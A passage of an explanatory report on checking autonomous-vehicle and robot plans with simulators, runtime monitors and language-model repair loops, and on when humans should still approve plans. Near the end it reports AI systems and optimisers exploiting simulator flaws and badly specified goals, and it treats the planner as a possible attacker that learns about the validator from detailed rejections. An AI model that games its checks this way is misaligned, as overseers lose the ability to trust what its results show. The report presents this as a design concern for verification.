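The car never missed a waypoint when the conditions held, at any tested tolerance. Ishii concludes that the monitor's judgement is sound, but the evidence for this is experimental. The theorem proves only that some sequence of commands would take the car to the waypoint, not that Autoware will issue those commands.

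The monitor raised a false alarm in about 1.3% of the stretches in which the car reached the waypoint in the simple simulator, and in 1.5% in AWSIM. Tightening the position tolerance from 0.2 m to 0.05 m raised these rates to about 9% and 8%. A tolerance therefore has to match what the software can achieve, because a stricter one causes rejections without making the car more accurate.

The monitor analyzed recordings, although Ishii considers it fast enough to run while the vehicle is driving. The study does not cover collisions, and it excludes 7 routes in the simple simulator and 19 in AWSIM that produced no log because planning or control failed. A complete validator would have to count those failures as rejections.

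### Returning simulator errors to a language model

When a language model writes the plan or the controller, a simulator can send the errors it detects back to the model for another attempt. *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol* (2026) does this with RobotStudio, a simulator for industrial robots. The simulation results determine whether a program is accepted and guide the next version. Reading the code would not have been enough, because some mistakes appeared only when the program ran in the simulated workstation.

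In *Test-Driven Agentic Framework for Reliable Robot Controller*, Tripathi, Akbarian Bafghi and Raissi (2026) built such a loop for a small wheeled robot. One language model writes the controller. A test suite runs it in the Webots simulator and reports, for example, a collision or how close the robot came to its goal. A second model edits the code, and if that fails, it adds a rule to the instructions for the next version. In one run, the robot got stuck, and the model added a rule to start a special manoeuvre after 25 steps without progress.

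Five language models from 2024 and 2025 each had five runs. In Webots, all five Claude Opus 4.5 runs produced a passing controller within two attempts, and all five GPT-4.1 runs did so within nine. On flat maps, the slowest model, GPT-4o, needed up to 15 attempts.

Tripathi and colleagues overstate their results when they call them ready to deploy. All the obstacles were static, and the loop tested each controller in the same world used to correct it. The model was also instructed to read the obstacles from the simulator's world file and use the robot's true position, neither of which a real robot has.

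*ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stronger test. Its coding agents study recordings of simulated drives and revise the rules that coordinate a neural driving model with hand-written skills such as passing an obstacle. The neural networks stay unchanged. The agents develop the rules on some routes, check on others that performance has not fallen, and never use a benchmark called Longest6 for revisions. Over three rounds of revision, one model's driving score on Longest6 rose from 25 to 36, then 44, then 52, and another's rose from 22 to 36, then 39, then 47.

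These gains on unseen routes are good evidence that the agents did more than memorise the tests. However, a score of 52 out of 100 is still far from safe driving. Every route also ran in CARLA, so the revised rules could depend on a flaw in that simulator. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that use on real roads needs further evaluation.

*Code Evolution for Control* (2026) found that a language model could write valid control code but needed explicit signals to work out why the code failed. This supports returning the cause with every rejection. *HuGo* (2026), which repairs control code for humanoid robots through small changes, stops after three failed attempts to improve the same version, because small changes cannot always repair the basic design. An automatic planner needs a similar limit, after which it starts again with a different plan or reports that it has no valid plan.

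### Obstacles to full automation

There is no general way to know in advance which planning time step will be short enough, and Della Penna and colleagues left the choice to UPMurphi's user. A validator can avoid choosing a time step for its own replay by tightening the tolerance until the result is clear, as in the loop above. The planner can also shorten its step after each rejection, but the program has to limit how often it does so, because the computation required can grow as steeply as in UPMurphi's generator problem.

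**Undecidable problems.** No algorithm can determine for every hybrid system whether it will reach an unsafe state, so no validator can give a definite answer for every plan and model. A validator can still be useful because it can return "undecided", and most practical plans are short and have few events. If a large share of plans comes back undecided, the engineers can simplify the model or have the planner avoid situations that are hard to decide, such as paths that barely touch a trigger.

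To save computing time on board, a validator can run the quick tests first and compute an enclosure only if a plan passes them narrowly. It can also use enclosures computed before deployment, as Nath and colleagues do. Neither approach helps when the vehicle meets a situation nobody prepared for, so it then has to use its fallback.

Even a low rate of false rejections adds up over a journey. Ishii's routes averaged about 17 stretches. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 1.3% per stretch would interrupt about one successful route in five. They probably occur in clusters, so the real share would be lower, but a car that stops without reason even once in ten journeys would be a nuisance and sometimes a danger. The remedy is to record rejected plans, replay them later with more accurate methods and correct whichever part of the error budget was too large. Loosening the threshold until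 the alarms stop would defeat the purpose of the check.

**Missing margins.** A program cannot apply a margin that exists only in a report or in an engineer's memory. Each limit needs a file entry that gives its value, units, source and range of validity, and the validator should not run if an entry is missing. Language models could help write these files, but their output needs checking. *PlannerForge* (2026), a set of language-model agents that test motion planners, sometimes invented scenario labels or used invalid vehicle identifiers. Its software therefore checks the format of each scored output and executes it before accepting it. Similar checks on a file of limits would catch a missing unit, but not a margin of 0.5 m that should have been 5 m.

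An optimiser that uses a simulator's results may find flaws in the simulator before it finds a good plan, as Harzer and colleagues' example showed on a small scale. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Dharna, Lu and colleagues collected 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems. In many of them, the system exploited a badly specified goal or a gap in the constraints. In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (2026), a search for better solar panels first produced designs with unconnected tiers floating in the air, and others that exploited the discrete steps in the optics simulator. A human expert and a coding agent found these problems one by one and changed the simulator or the scoring to block them.

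Patching known flaws is necessary but protects only against tricks somebody has noticed. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) argues that a verification system has to assume an attacker at least as capable as the model that writes the policies. Detailed feedback makes such an attacker harder to stop, because every explained rejection also gives the planner information about the validator. A sensible arrangement is to use one simulator for feedback and another, with different software and unseen test cases, for the final decision. The final simulator should return little more than a pass or fail, and engineers should limit the planner's attempts.

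### Whether a person should still sign off

The main argument for human approval is that the planner and the simulator can share errors. A person looking at a photograph of the road might notice a slope missing from both models, much as Perseverance's drivers noticed the sand ripples. The solar-panel search also needed an expert to recognise that its best designs were physically impossible. Dharna and colleagues recommend combining rigorous verification with human judgement. Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable, because a simulation cannot calculate that.

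A robot that makes a new plan every half second produces 7,200 plans an hour, too many for people to review. People are also poor at the parts of the check that computers do well. No reviewer would have spotted a collision that happened seven times in a million simulations. If almost every plan is sound, reviewers may start to approve plans without looking, and their approval then adds delay and a false sense of security.

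For vehicles that replan while moving, people should approve the validator's model, margins, range of conditions and fallback, and do so again whenever one of these changes. They should also regularly examine the rejected plans and a sample of the accepted ones. A person should still approve individual plans when they are rare, a failure would be very expensive and there is time to review them, as with a day's drive on Mars. That person needs independent information, such as new images of the terrain, because a review based only on the validator's report would repeat its mistakes.
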